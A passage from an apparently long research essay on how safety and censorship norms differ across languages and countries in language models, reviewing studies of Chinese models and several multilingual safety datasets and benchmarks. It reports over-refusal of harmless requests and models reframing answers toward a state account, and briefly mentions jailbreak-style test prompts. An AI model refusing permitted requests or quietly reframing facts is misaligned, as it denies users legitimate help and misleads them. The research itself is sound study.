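Frank also screened 46 models using 32 prompts about China and 32 similar prompts about Western countries or their allies. For example, the screen matched questions about Tiananmen Square with questions about Kent State University, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. Thirty-eight models gave usable results. Only four restricted the Chinese subjects at a rate more than 20 percentage points higher than the matched subjects: Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B (both 74 points), Amazon's Nova (38) and a model from the Chinese company Meituan (21). Twenty-nine models showed a difference of less than 10 points.

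An earlier version of the screen, with eight prompts of each kind, gave very different results. The gap for Kimi K2 was 88 points in that version and 9 with 32 prompts. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, the later Kimi K2.6 refused 85% of the requests set in China. The models may differ, but the tasks did too. Frank's prompts were mostly about events and leaders, while the requests in the other experiment were for help with political activity, and a model may discuss a protest from decades ago but refuse to help organise one.

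### Language and developer compared

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, directly compared the effects of language and developer. They asked nine open vision-language models about politically sensitive subjects, mostly by showing them photographs, and measured how often the answers promoted the Chinese government's account, for example by describing a column of tanks as a "military parade".

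| Developer | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (seven models) | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Other (two models) | 1.6% | 6.4% |

Both AI judges that scored the answers found that every model adopted the official account more often in Chinese. The effect of the developer's country is less certain. One judge found the official account about three times as often in the Chinese models' answers as in the others', while the second judge and a panel of human experts put the ratio at about 1.6. Only two models came from outside China, which also makes it hard to generalise.

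The Chinese models refused slightly less often in Chinese (4.1%) than in English (5.2%). Newer Qwen models tended to refuse less and reframe more. Between Qwen2-VL and Qwen3.5, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while state-aligned framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. A test that counted only refusals would therefore make Qwen3.5 look more open than Qwen2-VL. Users may find reframing harder to notice, because a refusal shows them that the model has withheld something.

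Pan and Xu found that refusals depended much more on a model's developer than on the language. They asked nine models, most of them from 2023, 145 questions about Chinese politics. In Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others refused less than 3% of the time. All the models tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between developers.

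### Political figures in six languages

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in each official UN language the model supported. The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often in Russian, at very high rates, as would be expected if companies mainly restricted answers for users at home. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, as did the French model Mistral, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese.

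The subject of the question better predicted the Chinese models' behaviour. Qwen and DeepSeek refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from elsewhere, which fits the results for requests set in China. Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, rarely refused such questions but often left out facts that most other models mentioned.

The high rates in Arabic may have little to do with politics. Noels and colleagues counted some answers as refusals when a model said it didn't know the person, and a model may know less about a politician in a language with less training text. Refusals were also rare, at 3.3% of all answers.

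### Restrictions in the weights and in the service

A company can restrict a model by training its weights or by adding filters to the service that runs it. A restriction in the weights remains when people download the model and run it themselves, while a filter affects only those who use the company's service.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, showed that DeepSeek-R1 has restrictions in its weights, so they apply even when people run the model on their own computers. They collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 would not answer properly, although three models from other companies did not treat them as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step for these questions. In 97% of cases it gave a standard statement praising or defending China, and in the rest it refused outright.

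Naseh and colleagues call such restrictions "local censorship", as opposed to the "global censorship" of requests that nearly all models refuse. This resembles the distinction between local and shared harms, and it matters when choosing test questions. An OpenAI model also refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing set of sensitive prompts about China, largely because many of them would be harmful in any country.

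Chinese chatbots also commonly use filters that are separate from the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent five of these chatbots 80 sensitive queries, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They found filters that check the user's message, web search results or the model's answer. Sometimes a filter blocked an answer that was almost finished, so the model would have answered without the filter. The filters worked the same way in tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship.

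Tests run through a company's service can confuse the service's filtering with the model's own refusals. When *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 Max on questions about Taiwan, some sensitive prompts produced error messages, which suggests that a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model. Liu and colleagues counted such blocks as refusals, so their figures describe what users of the services experience, not how much of the restriction would remain in a downloaded copy.

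### Training text, company choices and legal duties

Text written under censorship can influence a model even if its developer doesn't want to enforce Chinese rules. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compared answers to the same prompts in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, and Traditional Chinese, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, seven American models tended to give more neutral and less opinionated answers in Simplified Chinese. Only the script changed in each comparison, not the developer, so differences in the training text are the most likely cause.

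A 2026 *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues supports this explanation. They found state-controlled media in training data and showed that exposure to it can make a model more favourable to the institutions and leaders those media promote. Fortune (2026) notes that these findings aren't evidence that the Chinese government deliberately manipulated American models.

Training text can't easily explain all of this behavior. Pan and Xu argue that if it were the main cause of refusals, models should refuse far more in Chinese than in English, but the difference they found was fairly small. R1's standard statements also look more like a product of post-training, when developers teach a model how to respond, than something it picked up from ordinary web pages. GLM-4's accurate answers show that a Chinese developer can produce a model that discusses many of these subjects factually in Chinese.

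Legal duties help explain why companies would use both post-training and filters. The Interim Measures require companies to prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining models, and regulators can punish companies that don't comply. During a 2025 enforcement campaign, the authorities reported that several companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. A company that fears punishment may also make its model refuse too much, because a forbidden answer could harm the company more than an unnecessary refusal. This could explain why the Chinese models refused so much criticism that involved no organising. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

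The evidence that regulation caused these refusals is still indirect. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and other models on 30 less sensitive subjects, as one would expect if regulation were responsible. Of the four Chinese models in their study, ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate, at 10%, and was the only one from before the Interim Measures. This is also consistent with a legal cause, but the model's academic background might explain its low rate too.

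### Comparison with English anchors

The Chinese models show that a norm source's local rules can affect people who write in another language. Someone in London who asks in English for help with a petition in Shanghai may get a refusal based on Chinese rules, much as a Dane might get one based on the American drinking age. This makes premise 3, that local judgements can spread along with shared ones, more plausible. But it doesn't show that the refusals transferred from Chinese to English, because the companies may have trained their models to refuse in both languages, and their filters can block English messages directly.

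The results also suggest that a model's answers in a target language can reflect state censorship, not just the norms of the anchor or of the language's speakers. American models seem to have absorbed some effects of this censorship from Chinese text, and censored text is a poor guide to what Chinese speakers think. A developer trying to remove American defaults from a model's Chinese answers could end up replacing them with the Chinese government's positions, unless it checked the results with a range of Chinese speakers.

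The Chinese models applied different rules to different places even when the language stayed the same. This is useful for developers because it means a model should also be able to apply Danish law to a cocktail request from a user in Aarhus who writes in English.

The comparison with English anchors is weakest on how strong the restrictions are and how many conversations they affect. China's rules are deliberate, and companies have strong reasons to enforce them. An American default about alcohol may affect Danish users only because nobody considered them, so it could be much weaker and easier to change. Refusal rates in Chinese models therefore can't be used to estimate how often English defaults carry over into other languages. Most of China's political restrictions also concern China, a subject many users elsewhere rarely raise, whereas defaults about alcohol, medicine or raising children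 can affect everyday conversations in any country.

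## Using several anchors or local definitions of harm

Suppose a developer finds that a model refuses Danes' questions about cocktails but answers their questions about smacking children. Adding Danish training data may not help, because text in Danish can still reflect American judgements. Whether it helps depends on who wrote the new examples and who decided which of them are harmful.

### Four remedies that are easy to confuse

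Developers have four possible remedies, any of which they might call "multilingual" or "culturally aware" safety training. Of the 100 sensitive requests in the example, 60 are harmful by both standards, 15 only by the American standard, 10 only by the Danish one and 15 by neither. The table shows which requests each remedy affects.

| Remedy | What the developer adds | Effect on the 100 requests |
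|---|---|---|
| More languages, one definition of harm | Danish translations of American examples | More refusals among the 60 shared harms, but also among the 15 that only Americans consider harmful |
| Several anchor languages | Examples that Danes write and label themselves | Refusals of the 10 that only Danes consider harmful, if the Danish writers think of them |
| Local examples, common definition | Danish versions of harms on the American list | More refusals among the 60, where a shared harm takes a Danish form |
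| Local definitions | A Danish standard for Danish users | Answers to the 15 and refusals of the 10 |

RefusEU's balanced mix and XSafety, a test set in ten languages, both belong in the first row. *All Languages Matter* (2023) explains that XSafety's developers drew on existing safety collections, removed items tied to Chinese culture, and had professionals translate 200 requests for each of 14 safety issues. They also asked the translators to adapt requests that might not be harmful in another culture. Removing local items made the set more universal but also excluded the kind of request that would reveal a difference in norms. Qin and colleagues took every training request for their 2026 self-distillation method from XSafety.

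Training with several anchors can make a model refuse too much. If American refusals spread to Danish and Danish refusals spread to English, the model would refuse 85 of the 100 requests in both languages. By Danish labels, it would refuse 15 of 30 harmless requests, as many as a perfect copy of the American anchor would. By American labels, it would refuse 10 of 25 harmless requests. To prevent this, the Danish data must also include requests that Danes want the model to answer, such as the one for a cocktail recipe.

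### The Aya red-teaming data

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) introduced the split between global and local harms in safety training in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers marked each prompt as "global" if people everywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if recognising it takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. One local prompt asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't be educated.

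Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% were local, but the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. This range may reflect how the writers applied the label as much as differences between cultures, since the guidelines mention that writers got it wrong in many early submissions. The guidelines also use "local" for two different things. A question in Persian from a mother who calls her baby a "little monkey" is local because the phrase is very offensive in Persian. A question in Punjabi about how to consume marijuana is local because many countries allow it, and only this second kind involves a dispute about what people should be able to ask.

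To produce enough training data, Aakanksha and colleagues took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a language model write variations on them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This gave 5,457 safety examples in the six languages that their base model, an early version of Aya 23 8B, could handle. They trained on three mixes:

- **All safety:** only the 5,457 safety examples.
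- **15% safety:** the same examples plus 30,000 general ones, which is closer to how companies train their products.
- **No safety:** 60,000 general examples.

With the 15% mix, supervised fine-tuning cut harmful answers by 57% on a translated test. Adding DPO kept the reduction about the same, at 55%, but improved general quality, and GPT-4 picked the resulting model's answers over the original model's 71% of the time. On the prompts that native speakers wrote, harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic but only 32% in French, where they increased on local prompts.

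Aakanksha and colleagues also trained versions of the model on only one kind of harm. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning and DPO with the 15% mix. The first row is calculated from the reductions they report.

| Safety examples | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
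| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Global and local | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone worked best for both kinds of prompt. This is encouraging for developers who worry that local data will weaken protection against shared harms. Oddly, though, adding global examples to the local ones made the results worse, and the three versions differed by less than 2 points with supervised fine-tuning alone. Another experiment may therefore not find as large an advantage.

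Global-only training also cut harmful answers to local prompts by 59%, but this is weak evidence for premise 3, that disputed judgements spread along with shared ones. Most of the published local examples are attacks on particular groups, such as Dalits in India, and someone who had never heard of the Badjao would still see the harm after a one-sentence explanation. The experiment shows that refusals spread to unfamiliar versions of familiar harms. We can infer little from it about disputed requests, like the one for a cocktail recipe.

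The data mostly fits the third remedy, local examples under a common definition. Native speakers chose the prompts, but they worked from a list of nine harm categories, and GPT-4 decided which answers the model should imitate. GPT-4 was also more lenient than native speakers. On a sample of 100 global and local prompts, it labelled 31% of the original model's answers harmful, while native speakers labelled 57% harmful. After fine-tuning and DPO, the figures fell to 14% and 31%. By the speakers' labels, training nearly halved the rate of harmful answers, but the remaining rate was still about as high as GPT-4's estimate for the original model.

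Lemofouet and colleagues describe two later projects that take these approaches further. CultureGuard uses language models to adapt safety data to nine languages and native speakers to check the results. LionGuard 2 is a moderation system for Singapore, with harm categories specific to the country and examples in Singlish, the local variety of English. It outperformed commercial moderation tools across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that adding directly translated training data made it worse.

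### Local examples in 60 languages

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so the October 2026 template dataset, MSafeTemp, automates the third remedy. Its developers turned 200 English requests into more than 216,000 test prompts in 60 languages. They turned another 2,500 into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, most of them for training. As *How I Aligned Your Model* explains, the local details come from "cultural cards", lists of a culture's groups, organisations, events and institutions. One language model wrote the cards and another checked them. Only about 107,000 of the prompts contain these details, because the checks rejected many that didn't fit.

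Every prompt keeps the harm label of its English original, so the dataset can teach a model to recognise a forged Danish deed but not to reconsider whether an 18-year-old may have a cocktail. *MrGuard* (2025) took the same approach for a safety classifier, instructing a language model to adapt each message to the target culture without changing its safety label.

MSafeTemp includes many harmless prompts with the same structure as harmful ones, which should help a model answer requests that neither standard forbids. The results vary by model. The table shows harmful answers and over-refusals on the 60-language test for three models that had already received ordinary safety training.

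| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |

Training made all three models much safer on this test, but Olmo began to refuse one harmless request in five. All three also got worse at maths, with Llama's score on primary-school problems falling from 84% to 69%. The experiments don't show how much the local details contributed, because the researchers did not train a comparison model without them.

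The over-refusal figures are less certain than they look. One or two native or fluent speakers of each of 11 languages checked a sample of prompts. They rated the prompts natural and culturally fitting, but agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones. Some refusals counted as mistakes may therefore have been reasonable.

LinguaSafe, a 2025 test set, relies less on templates. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it combines translated prompts, prompts rewritten for another culture and prompts written by native speakers, in 12 languages including Malay and Bengali. It has about 45,000 entries, according to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of how changing the country in a prompt affects safety tests. Native prompts can contain local wording and situations that a translator would be unlikely to produce. But LinguaSafe classifies all its prompts using one list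 of harms, so it too tests local examples under a common definition.

### Definitions from national rules

BabelSafe comes closer to the fourth remedy because it gives each language its own rules, drawn from regulations and policy documents. Lemofouet and colleagues list a very similar benchmark, ML-Bench, which covers 14 languages and may be an earlier version of BabelSafe.

Existing safety classifiers did badly on BabelSafe's 20,000 test items. One version of Qwen3Guard caught 44% of plainly worded violations but only 4% of those phrased as professional or bureaucratic requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which received the relevant rule along with each request, caught 94% and 72%. BabelGuard-7B, which Zhao and colleagues trained on similar data, caught 99% and 97% when given the rule, but it flagged 19% of the harmless professional requests.

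These models differ in other ways besides whether they saw the rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Still, it suggests that a developer could apply local definitions by giving one classifier a different written policy for each country. That would be cheaper than training a separate model for each country, and people there could read their country's policy and object to it.

Laws about AI are a poor guide to what people consider harmful. BabelSafe has 40 rules for Spanish, all from the EU's AI Act. Six cover banned practices and biometrics, and four cover data protection. Most of the others concern companies' duties, such as keeping documents, reporting incidents and certifying products. The Act also applies in Denmark, but it would not change the judgements about the 15 requests that only Americans consider harmful or the 10 that only Danes do. Those judgements come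 from laws about alcohol and children, and from custom.

Rules also go out of date. BabelSafe's English rules come partly from a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Zhao and colleagues present their sources, some of which are drafts, as policy settings to test against, not as current legal requirements.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, started from countries instead of regulations. For each of ten countries, they tested 25 types of harm shared by all the countries and 25 specific to that country. A language model with web search proposed the specific types, and two native speakers who had lived in the country for at least 15 years chose among them. One of the South Korean types is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit instead of monthly rent. Fraud is a shared harm, so some of the country-specific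 types are local examples of shared ones.

A second part of the benchmark covers customs and laws that outsiders might not know. Each prompt asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions, in passing, something that would cause offence or legal trouble. For example, a user in Türkiye might be planning to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. The model passes if it points out the problem, and it doesn't have to refuse the request.

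The first part of the benchmark uses prompts designed to get around refusals. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to these 47% of the time on average, from 34% for Türkiye to 64% for the United Arab Emirates. Each country has its own prompts, so some sets may be harder than others. Models that resisted these prompts well did not always detect the cultural problems.

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 local models. Those with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent answers (r = −0.81). A government that replaces a foreign model with a national one could therefore see safety scores improve because the new model is worse at interpreting prompts.

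### Reward models for seven countries

Developers can also build local judgements into a reward model. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained a separate one for each of Chile, Mexico, South Africa, Israel, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated models' answers.

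Their method compares each country's choices with those of a "global" reward model, which other developers had trained on broad preference data. It first drops most pairs of answers on which the country and the global model agree, because these teach nothing distinctive. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

weight = min(1, e^((c − r)/β))

Here c is the global model's score for the answer the participant chose, r is its score for the answer the participant rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.82 if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.2 points higher than the chosen one, 0.37 if the gap is 1 point, and 0.05 if it is 3 points.

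Oh and colleagues reason that a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view, while a small one may be a subtle cultural preference. They say they don't assume that the global model is right, but their formula has much the same effect as that assumption when a community strongly disagrees with the mainstream. If Danes reject an answer that explains how to smack a child, and the global model scores that answer 3 points higher than the alternative, the Danish judgement has almost no effect on the training.

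The test results show the same trade-off. A single global model agreed with participants' choices 58.6% of the time, averaged over the seven countries. Ordinary training on all of a country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the tuned version of the new method raised it to 63.4%. But on preferences distinctive of each country, the new method reached only 28.7% agreement. Training on the disagreements without weights reached 63.0% on those preferences, but agreement on the full test fell to 46.9%.

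PRISM's conversations are in English, even those of people in Chile and Mexico. The reward models may therefore reflect the views of Chileans who are comfortable writing in English, and the experiments don't show whether the models would score Spanish answers the same way.

Tests in other languages can also draw on English material. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models on ten cultures, each in one language. They took their questions on values and everyday knowledge from English material, and GPT-4o translated them. The best model picked the right answer from four options 76.5% of the time. Reward models did well on safety and worst on values. Many also relied on surface features, such as the language of an answer or an explicit mention of the culture, so an answer might score well for Danish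 culture only because it names Denmark.

### If languages get different answers, people can choose the weaker one

If each language has its own safety standard, users can avoid a strict one by switching languages. For example, an American teenager who is refused a cocktail recipe in English could ask in Danish. This is a serious objection to separate standards for harms such as weapons or child abuse, because weak protection in one language can affect people everywhere.

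The gap matters less for the 25 requests on which American and Danish norms differ, since both forbid all 60 shared harms. The teenager would get a drink recipe that is legal for people of the same age in Denmark and appears in any bartending book. Developers can keep the gap small by applying one strict standard to the gravest harms, as Lucas and colleagues propose, and by testing whether local data has weakened that standard.

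### Spanish in Uruguay and Argentina

People who speak the same language can live under different laws. Spanish, for example, is an official language in about 20 countries. Someone who asks in Spanish where to buy cannabis could be in Uruguay, where registered adults can buy it legally from pharmacies, or in Argentina, where selling it for recreational use is a crime.

A single standard for Spanish would fail Uruguayans, but the failures would barely show in the model's overall error rate. Uruguay has about 3.5 million people, while roughly 500 million people speak Spanish as a first language. If the model wrongly refused every Uruguayan who asked this question, and Uruguayans asked it as often as everyone else, its error rate for the question in Spanish would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

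The available data would not help much. BabelSafe and XL-SafetyBench each use only Spain for Spanish and a single Gulf state for Arabic, which in XL-SafetyBench is the United Arab Emirates. Aakanksha and colleagues asked their writers to record the dialect of each prompt, which would allow a finer division. But dialect doesn't always distinguish one country from another, since many Uruguayans say *vos* for "you", as Argentinians do.

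The best solution is often an answer that doesn't require guessing the user's country. The model could say that registered adults in Uruguay can buy cannabis from pharmacies, that most other Spanish-speaking countries ban its sale, and that the user should check the local law. When the right response depends on the country, the model can ask where the user is. Users can lie about this, but they gain little by lying when the question is about cannabis or cocktails.

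People in one country don't share one set of norms either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions on locally sensitive subjects. Each question had three answers, all judged by three people, and on 79% of the questions at least two answers had majority support. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several cultural viewpoints are valid at once, but the figure mainly shows that people are willing to accept more than one answer. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, at least two answers would have had majority support on about 80% of the questions.

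A national survey they cite is better evidence of division. Young Malaysians split 49% to 48% over whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups, or to treat all races and religions equally. Among Malays, 73% favoured keeping the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A "Malaysian" label decided by majority vote would depend on which annotators voted. On such questions, a developer would do better to look for an answer that most groups accept, even if it is no group's first choice.

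### When local rules are unjust

Some local rules protect governments or majorities at other people's expense. The legal section of XL-SafetyBench's cultural test covers laws against blasphemy and insulting a monarch. If a developer defined harm by national law, refusing to help with a peaceful petition in Shanghai would count as correct behaviour.

One reply is that the people who live under a law are a separate source of norms from the government that wrote it. A developer who wants to know what Thais consider harmful can ask a range of Thais instead of copying the criminal code. But majorities can be unjust too. Sabadin and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to label anti-Black language as toxic. If none of the annotators in the Philippines are Badjao, their labels may miss insults that the Badjao would recognise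 at once.

Local knowledge also doesn't have to lead to a refusal. If a user in Bangkok asks for help with a joke about the king, the model can warn that publishing it could lead to prison and let the user decide. This protects the user without enforcing the law. Companies may not always have that choice, since some governments, including China's, punish companies whose models produce forbidden content. A developer that trains a model to refuse because of such a law should at least record the reason as a legal restriction and not as a harm that local people identified.

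### Communities with few annotators

A language with a few thousand speakers may have nobody with the time or training to write safety data, and anyone who could may not want to spend weeks on violent or hateful material.

Developers can get more use out of a small amount of human work. Aakanksha and colleagues built their training data from only 100 human-written prompts per language. Choi and colleagues used two people per country, which is too few to show how much people in a community disagree. Models can write cultural cards for a language that has no annotators, but they are likely to have the least information about the small communities that speak such languages.

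How developers use the people they have also matters. Danes would add little by labelling the 75 requests on which they agree with Americans, more by reviewing the disputed requests, and most by writing new ones.

### What a developer should record

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, outsiders need a record of where the model's judgements came from. The first three entries in that record are the anchor, the source of the norms and the people consulted. The table lists these for five of the datasets.

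| Dataset | Anchor | Norm source | People consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | One set of requests, in translation | The categories of existing safety collections | Professional translators |
| Aya red-teaming | None for the prompts | Nine set categories, with GPT-4 choosing between answers | Paid native speakers of eight languages |
| MSafeTemp | English | Labels on the English originals | One or two speakers in each of 11 languages |
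| BabelSafe | None | 17 regulations and policy documents, which GPT-5 turned into rules | Legal professionals and native-speaking annotators |
| XL-SafetyBench | None | A shared list of harms, plus local ones that a model proposed | Two native speakers per country |

The three datasets marked "None" in the second column may still reflect outside influence, because language models helped to make them and may have introduced their own defaults. The record should therefore include the models' names. It should also include the date of each norm source, since laws change, and the country whose norms the developer used for a language that several countries share.

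The remaining entries show how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones in each language, as labeled by that language's speakers. The perfect copy of the American anchor would answer 14% of the requests that Danish speakers label harmful and refuse 50% of those they label harmless. Publishing only one of the two rates can be badly misleading. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a moderation system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if the developer counts only false alarms, because a system that handles a language poorly may also flag little in it.

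They also recommend reporting the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a headline result, but warn that chance inflates it. Suppose a model wrongly refuses exactly 10% of harmless requests in each of 11 languages, and the developer tests 100 requests per language. The best and worst results would typically differ by 9 or 10 percentage points through chance alone. With 1,000 requests per language, the gap would shrink to about 3 points. The developer would need 1,000 Spanish requests from Uruguay alone to find out how the model treats Uruguayans.
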